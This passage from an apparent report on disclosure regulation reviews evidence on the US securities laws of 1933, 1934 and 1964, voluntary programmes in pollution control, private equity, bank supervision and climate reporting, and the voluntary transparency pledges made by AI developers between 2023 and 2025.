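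| Years after issue | Issues of 1923–28 | Issues of 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers lost nearly a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did better after that, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler discounted those results because a third of the earlier issues came out in 1928, just before the Depression, and because he thought the first year mattered most for speculative shares. He concluded that registration had "no important effect on the quality of new securities" and doubted that, after costs, the SEC had saved buyers of new issues a dollar.

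Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year. According to the law scholar Joel Seligman, they corrected errors in Stigler's figures and found that the later issues did better in all five years. When Stigler redid his own calculations, the later issues did better in four of the five years, though some of the margins were too small to rule out chance.

The two sides also disagreed about why the results of new issues had become less varied. In the first year, the standard deviation of Stigler's price ratios was 44 points for the earlier issues and 24 for the later ones. He suspected that the SEC had kept new companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of the 53 common stock issues he counted from 1923–27, but only six of 26 from 1949–54. Friend and Herman thought that better-informed buyers were surprised less often, and that they avoided risky issues once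 they knew the risks. Both explanations predict fewer young companies, so Stigler's figures don't show which is right. But if weak companies stopped selling shares because buyers could now see their weaknesses, the law was working as intended.

The main problem with Stigler's test is that a depression and a world war separate his two samples. Seligman adds that Stigler didn't match the shares by how strongly they responded to the market, and that he ignored dividends. The dividend criticism is a little unfair, because Stigler did estimate dividends for a few years. He found they were a larger part of investors' returns in the 1920s, so including them would probably have helped his case.

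### Listed companies and the 1934 Act

Later researchers avoided the two-decade gap by comparing companies over the same years. The 1934 Act applied to every company on the New York Stock Exchange, but those that had disclosed little had to change more. In 1973 George Benston compared companies that had published their sales before the Act with companies that hadn't. He found no sign in their share prices that investors valued the new disclosures.

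Friend and Westerfield replied in 1975 that the 193 companies in Benston's study that withheld their sales had all published their net income and a balance sheet. His test therefore compared companies that disclosed a lot with companies that disclosed slightly less. It suggests that adding a sales figure to existing accounts was worth little to investors, but it can't show what the accounts themselves were worth.

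Mahoney and Jianping Mei tested the Act in 2006 by looking at trading in the 30 days before and after each listed company first filed with the SEC. If the filings had contained important news, trading should have changed when they appeared. The market hardly reacted to them, though it did react significantly when companies announced their earnings. This is good evidence that the filings held few surprises, as the theory of unraveling predicts. It is weaker evidence about the Act's penalties, which could have made all of a company's later statements more believable without causing any reaction on the day it filed.

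Daines and Jones (2012), in *Truth or Consequences*, examined bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen their spreads when they fear that the other party knows more than they do. Daines and Jones couldn't identify any newly required item that narrowed spreads or was otherwise useful to investors, but they found evidence that the Act's penalties let companies credibly commit to accurate disclosure.

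Daines and Jones, like Benston, sorted companies by single items, such as whether they had published their sales. A company might withhold that figure and be open about everything else. Zhao and colleagues instead scored the 1933 accounts of 523 companies on ten items in the income statement and balance sheet, the quality of the auditor, and whether the company valued its intangible assets cautiously. They then compared the worst tenth with the best tenth. In the worst tenth, 22% had no auditor and only 37% published their sales, while 91% of the best tenth published theirs.

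Researchers measured how much each company's share price moved for reasons specific to that company. Between 1932 and 1936, this volatility fell about 10% more among the worst disclosers than among the best. The worst disclosers' shares also became easier to trade, which counts against the possibility that prices were calmer only because fewer people were trading.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Act made shares harder to manipulate, because it is easier to spread false hopes about a company that publishes little, but they acknowledge that they couldn't measure manipulation directly. The effect also shrank when they didn't filter out market-wide movements, lost statistical significance when they compared the worst and best fifths of companies, and disappeared when they sorted companies by sales disclosure alone. At best, the Act steadied the share prices of about fifty companies that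 had disclosed unusually little.

Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, found a more specific benefit. After the Act, share prices moved further in the three days around an earnings announcement for a given amount of good or bad news. The increase was greater for companies that had withheld their sales figures, and in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively.

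Companies only gradually began to report their sales after 1934, but the stronger response to earnings appeared at once. Binz and Graham infer from this timing that other parts of the Act, such as its enforcement, mattered more than the sales figure. A stronger response could also mean that investors were learning less from other sources between announcements. Even if investors benefited, there may not have been a net benefit, because companies had to pay for it. Binz and Graham note that if earlier researchers were right to find no overall effect on welfare, the Act's costs must have roughly matched the gain to investors.

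### Over-the-counter companies before 1964

The over-the-counter companies that Congress had left out of the law faced only a faint threat of regulation for nearly thirty years. Officials and politicians often called for the law to cover them, but a 1949 Senate bill and a 1961 proposal from William Cary, the new head of the SEC, both failed. In a random sample of these companies from 1962, the SEC found that more than a quarter had provided no financial report that year. When companies asked shareholders to vote for directors, 95% of the requests left out managers' pay.

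Many of these companies could probably have joined an exchange. Of the 1,033 whose market value Greenstone and colleagues could establish, about half were worth more than the smallest quarter of companies on the New York and American exchanges. Many people at the time believed that such companies stayed off the exchanges to avoid the disclosure rules. This fits the bargaining models, in which firms offer little when a law is unlikely to pass, though some companies surely had other reasons not to list.

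The threat became serious in April 1963, when the SEC published the first part of a large study of the securities markets and recommended a law. The Senate passed a bill that July, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the final version in August 1964. Business groups had complained about the cost, but the president of the American Stock Exchange estimated it at $1,500 to $3,000 a year for most of the companies involved.

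### How investors responded to the 1964 law

Greenstone and colleagues used the uneven reach of the 1964 law to measure its effect. They collected weekly share prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies from old copies of the newspaper Barron's and sorted the companies into four groups, with listed companies as a fifth:

| Group | Companies | Duties before the law | Duties expected after it |
|---|---|---|---|
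| Newly covered | 240 | None | All four |
| Partly covered before | 738 | Two | All four |
| Too small, not filing reports | 124 | None | None |
| Too small, filing reports | 94 | Two | Two |
| Listed on an exchange | 1,915 | All four | All four |

They sorted companies by their size and reporting in 1962, before the bill existed. Sorting by eventual compliance would have put companies that had grown past the size threshold in the affected group, and that growth alone would have made the group's returns look high. They compared each over-the-counter group with listed companies of similar market value and book-to-market ratio, because both help predict returns.

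Their most direct test used the dates on which the SEC announced that each company had first complied. These dates varied with the end of each company's financial year, so a general rise in the market can't explain gains around them. Because news of a filing could leak out before the announcement, they looked at a ten-week period. Over those weeks, the shares of companies that complied rose about 3.5% more than expected, with no unusual gains in the weeks before or after.

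An announcement moves a share price only to the extent that it surprises investors. Suppose compliance makes a company's shares worth 10% more, and investors already think it 65% likely that the company will comply. The price then already includes 6.5 percentage points of the gain, and the announcement adds the remaining 3.5. The full value of the law could therefore be much larger than 3.5%.

The gain was about the same for newly covered companies as for those that had been partly covered before. Investors may have been more surprised when the partly covered companies complied. Or they may have cared more about the rules on proxy statements and insider trading, which were new to both groups, than about the accounts.

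To estimate the full effect, Greenstone and colleagues measured stock returns from January 1963, before the Senate took up the bill, to November 1965, when most of the affected companies had complied. Shares in newly covered companies returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than shares in similar listed companies. Shares in companies that were already partly covered returned between 1.9% and 8.4% more, a difference that could have been due to chance.

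The range of 11.5% to 22.1% depends on a standard statistical adjustment for market-wide movements and for the different returns that small companies, companies that are cheap relative to their book value, and shares that have recently risen tend to earn. Without the adjustment, newly covered companies outperformed similar listed ones by only 7.8%, which was not statistically significant.

Other evidence in the paper doesn't depend on the adjustment. Newly covered companies returned 55.9% over the whole period, after subtracting the return on a safe investment. Companies that were already partly covered returned 43.8%, and the two groups of companies too small to be covered returned 38.0% and 31.7%. The returns of the listed companies matched to each group did not rank in this order. Greenstone and colleagues also repeated their tests on the 58 weeks to the end of 1966, when investors were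 learning almost nothing new about the law, and found no unusual returns in any group.

Newly covered companies also increased their profits and sales more than listed companies did between 1962 and 1966. Greenstone and colleagues think managers may have served shareholders better once they had to disclose more. However, 1962 was well before the law, and most of these companies complied only in 1965, so they may have been growing quickly for other reasons, which may also have raised their share prices. The lack of unusual returns in the 58 weeks afterwards is some evidence against this, but that is a short period.

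In 2004 Allen Ferrell found little difference between the returns of over-the-counter and listed companies around the time of the same law. But he didn't separate the companies that were new to disclosure from the rest. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the companies in the price tables he used were already registered with the SEC, so he could easily have missed an effect on the remaining quarter.

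The newly covered companies were unusual because most had given up a listing or a public offering that would have obliged them to disclose. Their managers may have had more to hide than most, in which case the law would have done less for the average company. It's also possible that the law would have done more for the average company, because managers who own many shares gain when the price rises, and those with the most to gain from disclosure may already have chosen it.

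### Why a higher share price isn't a gain for everyone

The estimates imply that shareholders of the newly covered companies in the sample gained between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion, in 2005 dollars, because of the 1964 law. Some of that gain may have come from the companies' managers.

Greenstone and colleagues treat the rise in market value as the most that society could have gained from the change at these companies, because some of that rise may be money that managers lost. Suppose managers pay themselves $10 million more than their work is worth, then stop out of shame when a new disclosure law takes effect. Shareholders gain the $10 million that managers lose, so the law has only moved money from one group to the other. Now suppose the managers had spent the $10 million on a lavish office that was worth only $4 million to them. When the spending stops, shareholders still gain $10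 million but managers lose only $4 million, for a net gain of $6 million. The share price rises by the same amount in both cases.

Other effects of a disclosure law don't appear in these share prices. Taxpayers pay for the regulator, and competitors may profit from what a company discloses. New companies may find it easier to raise money because investors trust them more. A law could also do good while lowering a company's share price, for example by making the company reveal that its product injures people who never bought its shares.

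### Small companies that left

In 1999 the same duties began to apply to much smaller companies, whose shares traded on the OTC Bulletin Board. According to Greenstone and colleagues, Bushee and Leuz (2005) found that a large fraction of these companies left the board instead of complying, and that those that decided to leave lost between 6% and 25% of their market value. Part of that fall may have come from losing a convenient place to trade, and part from investors wondering what the companies didn't want to show them.

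Companies in Bushee and Leuz's sample were worth about $9 million on average, compared with about $280 million for the companies newly covered in 1964, after adjusting for inflation. The cost of filing would therefore have been a greater burden for the smaller companies. They could also avoid the 1999 rule by leaving the OTC Bulletin Board, whereas the 1964 law applied to any company with enough assets and shareholders, wherever its shares traded.

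### Where a legal duty adds most

These results are mostly consistent with a legal duty adding little where an exchange already requires disclosure and a lot where nobody does. The New York Stock Exchange's listing rules already required disclosure, and researchers have struggled to find any effect of the 1934 Act on the average company listed there. The effects they did find were mainly among companies that had disclosed less than their peers. The companies that gained most from the 1964 amendments were those with no earlier duties to the SEC.

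Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that compulsory disclosure helps most where disclosure was weakest. Before 1933 the New York Stock Exchange had no control over prospectuses, and many of them said very little, so the Securities Act should have helped buyers of new issues a great deal. Stigler's figures show at most a modest improvement, even after Friend and Herman's corrections. The test may have been too crude to detect a larger one, or, as Hilke argues, state laws may already have required much of the same information. Zhao and colleagues found that after 1934 volatility fell 20% to 30% more on the Exchange than among over-the-counter shares, which the 1934 Act hardly affected. That suggests a substantial effect in the market that already had the best disclosure rules, although the researchers lacked the data to control for other differences between the two markets.

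The Bulletin Board shows that requiring disclosure for the first time can also do harm. Very small companies may have stayed silent because reporting cost them more than it was worth, as in Verrecchia's model. A legal duty therefore seems most useful for companies that are large enough to afford reporting but whose managers have their own reasons to avoid it.

The law may also have helped more by making information believable than by adding to it. The companies newly covered in 1964 already published some information. Greenstone and colleagues found accounting data for nearly all of those that appeared in at least one of two standard investors' manuals, and excluded the rest. But investors had little protection if the figures were wrong, because state courts generally didn't let them sue an accountant for negligence unless they had dealt with the accountant directly. Evidence from the New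 York Stock Exchange also supports this view. Daines and Jones found value in the Act's penalties but in none of the new disclosure items, and Binz and Graham found that prices responded to earnings more strongly before most of the missing sales figures had appeared. This evidence favours Mahoney's proposal that exchanges write the disclosure rules while the SEC punishes companies that break them.

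Some investors can enforce disclosure without a regulator. An article for the Cato Institute compares junk bonds, which fall under the securities laws, with leveraged loans, which companies of similar risk sell to much the same investors but which the disclosure rules don't cover. The loan agreements require companies to report to their lenders and provide annual audited accounts. Because more and more companies are choosing loans over bonds, the article concludes that the rules must be of little use to these investors. That conclusion is too strong, since the article also gives other reasons for the growth in loans, such as changes in bank regulation and the rise of debt-funded takeovers. The loans do show that large investors can obtain audited accounts by contract, but someone who owned a few shares in an over-the-counter company in 1962 lacked the bargaining power to do the same.

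## Whether threats made voluntary programmes work in finance, pollution control and climate reporting

The New York Stock Exchange could deny companies a place to trade their shares. Most later voluntary programmes had much less to withhold, so they depended more on whether firms feared a law. The best-documented are an American programme to cut toxic pollution, two schemes in finance, and an international effort to get companies to report on climate change. This section compares who threatened the firms, who wrote the standard, who checked compliance, what the firms did and what happened next.

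### Toxic chemicals and the 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set two targets for its 33/50 programme: to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that the agency first invited the 509 companies that released the most, and eventually invited 10,167. Only 1,294 accepted, but they had produced 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

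Companies that joined had to file a plan but didn't have to set a numerical target, and they faced no penalty for missing their goals or dropping out. The EPA made no open threat. It offered publicity, technical help and certificates. Companies' pollution figures came from the compulsory Toxics Release Inventory.

The EPA announced that releases had halved by 1994, a year early. But it was counting from 1988, three years before the programme began, and an international treaty to protect the ozone layer was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals. Innes and Sam give figures that start later:

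| Releases | Fall from 1990 to 1996 |
|---|---|
| The 17 chemicals | 52% |
| The 15 chemicals not covered by the ozone treaty | 45% |
| The 17 chemicals, companies that joined | 59% |
| The 17 chemicals, companies that didn't join | 43% |
| Other chemicals in the Inventory | 25% |

Companies that stayed out of the programme also cut their releases substantially, so the programme can't have caused all of the fall among participants.

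Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, produced the first favourable estimate. They studied the chemical industry and, after correcting for companies' choice of whether to join, found that joining significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam put the reduction at just under 19%. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that participants spent money on the changes.

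Vidovic and Khanna (2007) disagreed. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, they studied 19 industry groups and concluded that releases fell because of an independent trend, which means participants would have cut theirs without the programme.

In 2011 Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined the programme, comparing those that had made their own commitment to the EPA with those that hadn't. The facilities with their own commitment did not cut their releases any more than the rest. This is good evidence that a facility's own pledge had little effect, but it can't rule out an effect on whole companies, because a head office that joined might have told all its plants to pollute less. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, a 2012 article that also used facility data, found that participants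 cut their releases faster than nonparticipants, though the effect was weaker when the researchers recorded participation only by company.

Innes and Sam allowed for the trend and still estimated that by 1995 the programme had cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. Their method may exaggerate the effect, because they measured releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, and the average participant released nearly eight times as much as the average nonparticipant. If every company had cut its releases by 40% for unrelated reasons, participants would have shown a much bigger fall in pounds, and Innes and Sam might have attributed the difference to the programme.

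In percentage terms the gap was smaller. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 50% at the average participant and 34% at the average nonparticipant. Between 1988 and 1990, the companies that later joined had cut their releases by only 18.5% in total, compared with 35.5% among the others. Participants went from cutting more slowly than nonparticipants to cutting faster, which is some evidence that the programme helped.

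### Why companies joined 33/50

Innes and Sam found that one motive for joining was to face less scrutiny from regulators, although the EPA had told companies that joining would not affect how it enforced pollution law. Companies were more likely to join if inspectors had visited them often, and recent enforcement action raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. After companies joined, inspections of their facilities fell by an estimated 26% to 37% by 1995, depending on the method, and the likelihood of enforcement action fell by 44%. These estimates allow for participants also polluting less.

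Companies therefore seem to have joined partly to get relief from existing laws. Innes and Sam also found some sign of preemption, since companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They found no evidence that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers.

This makes 33/50 a doubtful example of a programme with no threat behind it. Vidovic and Khanna describe it that way because the programme itself contained no penalty, but a company with a poor record had reason to please a regulator that could fine it. Relief from inspection also poses a risk to the public, because inspectors may miss violations at companies they no longer visit.

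A 2007 article in the magazine Resources summarised case studies of 33/50 and several other voluntary programmes. It found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements, and advised against using voluntary programmes where the public wants major changes in behaviour.

### Agreements with regulators who couldn't carry out a threat

Four successive agreements with the leather tanneries of León, Mexico, show more clearly what happens when a threat is empty. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements When Regulatory Capacity Is Weak* (Blackman, Lyon and Sisto, 2006) describes them. Each time, the tanners promised to treat their wastewater and handle their toxic waste properly within two to four years. In return, the local authorities promised not to fine them in the meantime. Senior federal officials signed the agreements, which received plenty of publicity, but the tanners mostly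 ignored them.

The tanners had little to fear, because the city had no rules on what they could discharge into its sewers when the agreements began. A tanner who had already outlasted one grace period also had good reason to expect another. Blackman and colleagues report similar results from Colombia, where a study of 13 agreements found negligible compliance, although a nationwide agreement in Brazil did apparently reduce benzene emissions.

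In their model, such agreements can still do more good than harm, provided that somebody eventually penalises the firms that break them. A grace period makes firms invest less at first, but they invest more later if breaking a well-publicised promise exposes them to heavier penalties.

Firms also need to believe that the government will leave them alone if they comply. Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, compared four countries and argued that both the threat to regulate and the promise not to are hard to make where power is divided. In the United States, several federal departments and congressional committees share control of environmental policy, and opponents can challenge an agreement in court. The country had about 40 voluntary environmental agreements at the time, but none explicitly replaced regulation for a whole industry.

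The Netherlands had more than 100 negotiated agreements. Some replaced regulation, and the government made agreements legally binding contracts by linking them to companies' operating permits. In Germany, the main industry associations promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level within ten years, and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. Four years later, a new government introduced one anyway, though with lower rates for industry.

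### Private equity and the Walker guidelines

Private equity firms raise money from investors, borrow more, and use it to buy companies that they hope to improve and sell. When a purchase takes a company off the stock exchange, the company no longer has to report as much to the public. UK Private Capital's *The Walker Guidelines and Private Equity Reporting Group* describes how newspapers, trade unions and politicians put pressure on the British industry over this in 2007, which led to hearings before the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

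The industry's trade association, the BVCA (now UK Private Capital), had asked the banker Sir David Walker to write a voluntary standard. Most of his advisers came from private equity firms. The Treasury Committee's interim report called for an independent body to monitor the code, as Personnel Today reported in *House of Commons Treasury Select Committee report on equity buyouts*. Walker's draft had relied on press scrutiny and pressure from other firms, but his final guidelines of November 2007 included a monitoring group with an independent majority.

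Walker was open about the threat. He told the committee that firms would all commit to the guidelines or attract the "wrath" of the committee and Parliament, according to Private Funds CFO's *Walker says firms will comply or face parliament's wrath*. The main formal penalty was expulsion from the BVCA.

The guidelines covered large British companies that private equity firms had bought. Each company was to publish an annual report on its website within six months of its year-end and a short mid-year update, or explain why it had not. The report had to name the company's owners and directors, explain its financial risks, including those from debt, and review the business roughly as the law required listed companies to. Private equity firms also had to describe themselves and their investors on their own websites.

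Critics thought the final guidelines were too lenient on the industry. The guidelines gave companies two months longer to publish their annual reports than the draft had. Walker had also originally proposed that each private equity firm publish an analysis of how much of its profit came from borrowing, rising markets or better management. In the final version, firms supplied this information anonymously for an industry-wide study. Walker argued that without an agreed template, firms might "cook the books". John McFall, who chaired the committee, called the analysis "watered down" and was unsure how anyone would enforce the guidelines. The trade union Unite said in written evidence to the committee that self-regulation did not work, and that companies owned by private equity firms should have the same legal duties as listed ones.

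The annual reviews show how well firms complied:

| Review | Result |
|---|---|
| First | Half of 32 private equity firms complied fully |
| 2010 | 27 of 32 sampled companies were satisfactory at first, and the other five after making corrections |
| 2015 | 95% of sampled companies reached a good standard |
| 2016 | 57% reached a good standard |
| 2018 | All sampled companies complied, up from 79% before |
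| 2023 | 60% reached a good standard |
| 2024 | 43% reached a good standard |
| 2025 | 56% reached a good standard; 11 of all 98 companies failed to comply |

Only half of private equity firms complied fully at first, as Private Funds CFO reported in *Private equity firms struggle to comply with Walker rules*, but a year later all 34 did. The companies they owned also did well in the early years. According to the Guidelines Monitoring Group's *Third report* (2010), the accounting firm PwC checked a sample of 32 companies against 14 criteria each and found 21 shortcomings in 448 checks. The group had also commissioned a comparison with 350 large listed companies, which found that companies owned by private equity reported to a generally similar standard. The voluntary code had therefore come close to matching a legal duty, though this evidence comes from a body that the industry set up.

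The later ratings are harder to interpret. Nearly half of the companies sampled in 2016, when ratings fell sharply, were new to the process, according to *UK* (2016) on the blog Corporate Law and Governance. Many of the companies that missed a good rating in 2024 did so because of a single area of disclosure, UK Private Capital reported in *Record number of firms comply with private equity financial reporting* (2024). Companies haven't kept up the standard of 2015, though their ratings haven't declined steadily.

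The 2025 review gives the best clue to why firms comply. UK Private Capital's *Private equity backed businesses show increased standards of disclosure and compliance* (2025) notes that none of the 11 companies that failed to comply belonged to the BVCA, so the association couldn't expel them. But firms that dislike publicity may also be less likely to join, so the threat of expulsion may not be why members comply. The monitoring group does name each company that fails, along with its owner, but this evidently didn't persuade those 11.

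The guidelines are still voluntary, so if the industry wanted to avoid a law of the kind Unite wanted, it succeeded. The public got reports from nearly 90% of the companies covered, but not the profit analysis for each firm that Walker first proposed.

### Investment banks that volunteered for supervision

A second programme in finance failed, although it involved supervision rather than public disclosure. In 2004 the SEC invited the largest American investment banks to let it supervise their whole business. It already regulated their brokerage arms but had no legal power over the parent companies. The threat came from Europe, where new rules allowed regulators to impose extra controls on foreign financial groups that no one supervised as a whole. The SEC also rewarded banks that volunteered by letting their brokerage arms use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

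Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined and gave the SEC confidential information about their risks. In March 2008 Bear Stearns nearly went bankrupt and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had seen warning signs, including the bank's heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made it reduce that concentration. By late September Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and the other two were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme and said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

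Cox blamed the banks' freedom to opt out. That freedom probably weakened the SEC's position, but some banks under compulsory supervision, such as Citigroup, also needed a rescue that year. The inspector general's findings point to a different problem, that the SEC had the information and didn't act on it. Investors might have reacted sooner, but the reports were confidential.

### Climate reporting while it was voluntary

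In the early 2000s a nonprofit called the Carbon Disclosure Project began sending large companies a questionnaire, on behalf of investors, about their emissions and their risks from climate change. No law required companies to answer. *Responding to Public and Private Politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) examined which companies in the Standard & Poor's 500 index took part. Companies were more likely to take part when American states threatened to regulate greenhouse gases from their industry or from other industries. They were also more likely to take part when there had been shareholder resolutions about climate change at the company itself or at others in its industry.

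This is the most direct evidence among these programmes that a regulatory threat can produce disclosure. It also suggests that a threat can influence companies it doesn't target, since companies seem to have treated a law aimed at others as a warning. But the study measured whether companies took part, which is only the first of the six tests of transparency, and a company could give evasive answers to the questionnaire and still count as taking part.

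Companies that join a voluntary programme can choose what to report. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, compared what electric utilities told a voluntary US government register with their actual emissions. Utilities that joined the register reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out reduced theirs. The register let companies report on single projects, so a utility could claim a 100,000-tonne reduction for a new wind farm and leave out a coal plant that added 300,000 tonnes.

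A common standard was supposed to prevent this. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Its members came mostly from banks, insurers, other large companies and accounting firms. In 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures covering how a company governs climate risk, how the risk affects its strategy, how it manages the risk, and what figures and targets it uses.

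In its last report, in 2023, the task force found that 58% of the large companies it reviewed had made at least five of its 11 recommended disclosures for 2022, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% had made all 11. Companies were least likely to explain whether their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, which is the disclosure where a company with a weak strategy has the most to hide.

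Even the growth wasn't all voluntary. Britain announced in 2020 that it would make this reporting compulsory across the economy by 2025, and other governments were making similar plans. Some companies were therefore preparing for a law they already knew was coming, which made the threat highly credible.

In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to recognise each kind of disclosure in company reports, and used it to study what companies did after publicly endorsing the task force. They concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk and that companies reported mainly the information that mattered least. Companies disclosed particularly little about strategy and about figures and targets. The researchers thought only compulsory reporting would solve the problem, but they could not test this because they studied voluntary reporting.

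### What changed when climate reporting became compulsory

By the time governments wanted a law, voluntary reporting had given them a tested template and shown where companies' reports were weakest. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies first reported in inconsistent formats, outside researchers collected and measured what they published, and the task force then supplied a common vocabulary. International standard setters based their 2023 climate standard on that vocabulary.

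In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. A 2021 study by Downar and others, cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The study measured emissions at sites covered by the European Union's carbon market, whose public register already listed each site's emissions. The requirement may therefore have worked by putting figures that were already public where investors would notice them.

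An eight per cent cut is meaningful for a reporting rule. But Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so it is hard to be sure how much of the cut came from reporting. Lower emissions also don't show that companies' reports became more candid.

Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2024) compared 65 countries in *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*. They found that shares became easier to trade after a country required companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters, which suggests that the reports gave investors new information. The effect was strongest where a government body rather than a stock exchange imposed the requirement, and where companies could not opt out by explaining why they had not complied. Companies that had been hardest for outsiders to understand benefited most, much as the companies newly covered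 by the 1964 securities law had.

Governments have since taken different approaches. The international standard binds companies only where a country adopts it. Britain has required its largest companies to make disclosures based on the task force's recommendations since 2022. In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate reporting rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. California passed a law that was to make companies with revenue above $1 billion start reporting their emissions in 2026. In November 2025, an appeals court suspended a related California law on climate risks while it considered a challenge.

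The European Union passed the broadest reporting duty, but in December 2025 its lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Mandates, like threats, can therefore weaken when politics change. If a company stopped reporting in 2025 because it no longer expected an American rule, its behaviour would match the predictions of the bargaining models.

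### What the more successful programmes had in common

| Programme | Source of pressure | Who wrote the standard | Who checked | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Enforcement of existing pollution law | EPA | Anyone, using a compulsory register | About one in eight of those invited joined; researchers dispute the effect |
| Walker guidelines | Parliament and trade unions | Walker, for the trade association | A monitoring group, with PwC | 87 of 98 companies complied in 2025 |
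| Investment bank supervision | European regulators | SEC | SEC | Five large banks joined; the SEC closed it in 2008 |
| TCFD | Possible national laws | A task force, mainly from industry | The task force counted disclosures | 4% of companies made all 11 disclosures for 2022 |

The Walker guidelines have the best record on disclosure. The 33/50 programme may have reduced pollution, and the TCFD got many companies to report at least some information. With so few cases, any list of the features they share is partly guesswork, but these programmes differ from the failures in some clear ways.

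One difference between these programmes is whether outsiders could find out what each firm had done. Researchers could use the Toxics Release Inventory to check 33/50 without relying on what participants chose to tell them, so they can still debate the programme's effect. The Walker monitors read individual reports, asked for corrections and eventually published the names of companies that refused. By contrast, the SEC did not publish the investment banks' reports.

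The better programmes also had definite requirements. Walker largely borrowed what the law already required of listed companies, so firms knew how to comply and PwC knew what to look for. The TCFD had a clear list too, but a company could publicly endorse it and then report only the easy items. The task force published totals rather than challenging individual companies. Walker could borrow from the law because lawmakers had already decided what a good company report should contain. An industry with no such law has to decide that before it can set definite requirements.

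Firms also had something to lose individually. A private equity firm could lose its BVCA membership, and a polluter with a bad record could expect more inspections if it stayed out of 33/50. Free riding is easier when a threat is aimed at a whole industry, and even the Walker guidelines had little influence on firms outside the BVCA.

Finally, the firms had reason to think that complying would help them avoid something worse, though this was not certain even for private equity. In Buyouts' *Walker adds new weapon to private equity's PR armoury*, a senior industry figure worried that if the code worked, people would want to extend it to every firm, and if it failed, they would call for a law. A firm that expects regulation whatever it does has little reason to volunteer, except to get a head start on complying.

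## What AI developers reported under voluntary pledges

Between 2023 and 2025, governments asked AI developers to publish information about their models under three voluntary schemes. None had a penalty for companies that broke their pledges, and only the first came with an open suggestion that regulation might follow.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the commitments concerned conduct, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). In the one commitment on disclosure, the companies promised "transparency reports" covering what their systems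 could and couldn't do, which uses were appropriate, and security and social risks such as bias, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

The threat of regulation was fairly open. When the White House announced the companies' commitments, it also said it was preparing an executive order and seeking legislation, according to *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Joe Biden issued an order that autumn, but the pledges remained in place after his successor rescinded it.

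The first version of the pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore did not require a company to publish a report on a new model that merely matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The second set of pledges came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including most of the large American developers, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each promised to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company had to say in its framework which levels of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would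 stay below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish the details.

There was little threat of regulation behind the Seoul pledges. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that when a reporter asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The quoted reply gave no date for a law. The ministry had some reason to worry about relying on promises. Four developers had agreed at an earlier summit to let government testers examine their models before release, but Politico reported a month before Seoul that three of them had not yet done so.

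In February 2025, the G7 group of large democracies launched the third scheme, the Hiroshima reporting framework. Companies answer a long questionnaire about their practices in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, describes the stakes for companies as reputational. The framework is therefore close to pure voluntary disclosure, except that all participating companies answer the same questions.

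### How the White House pledges scored

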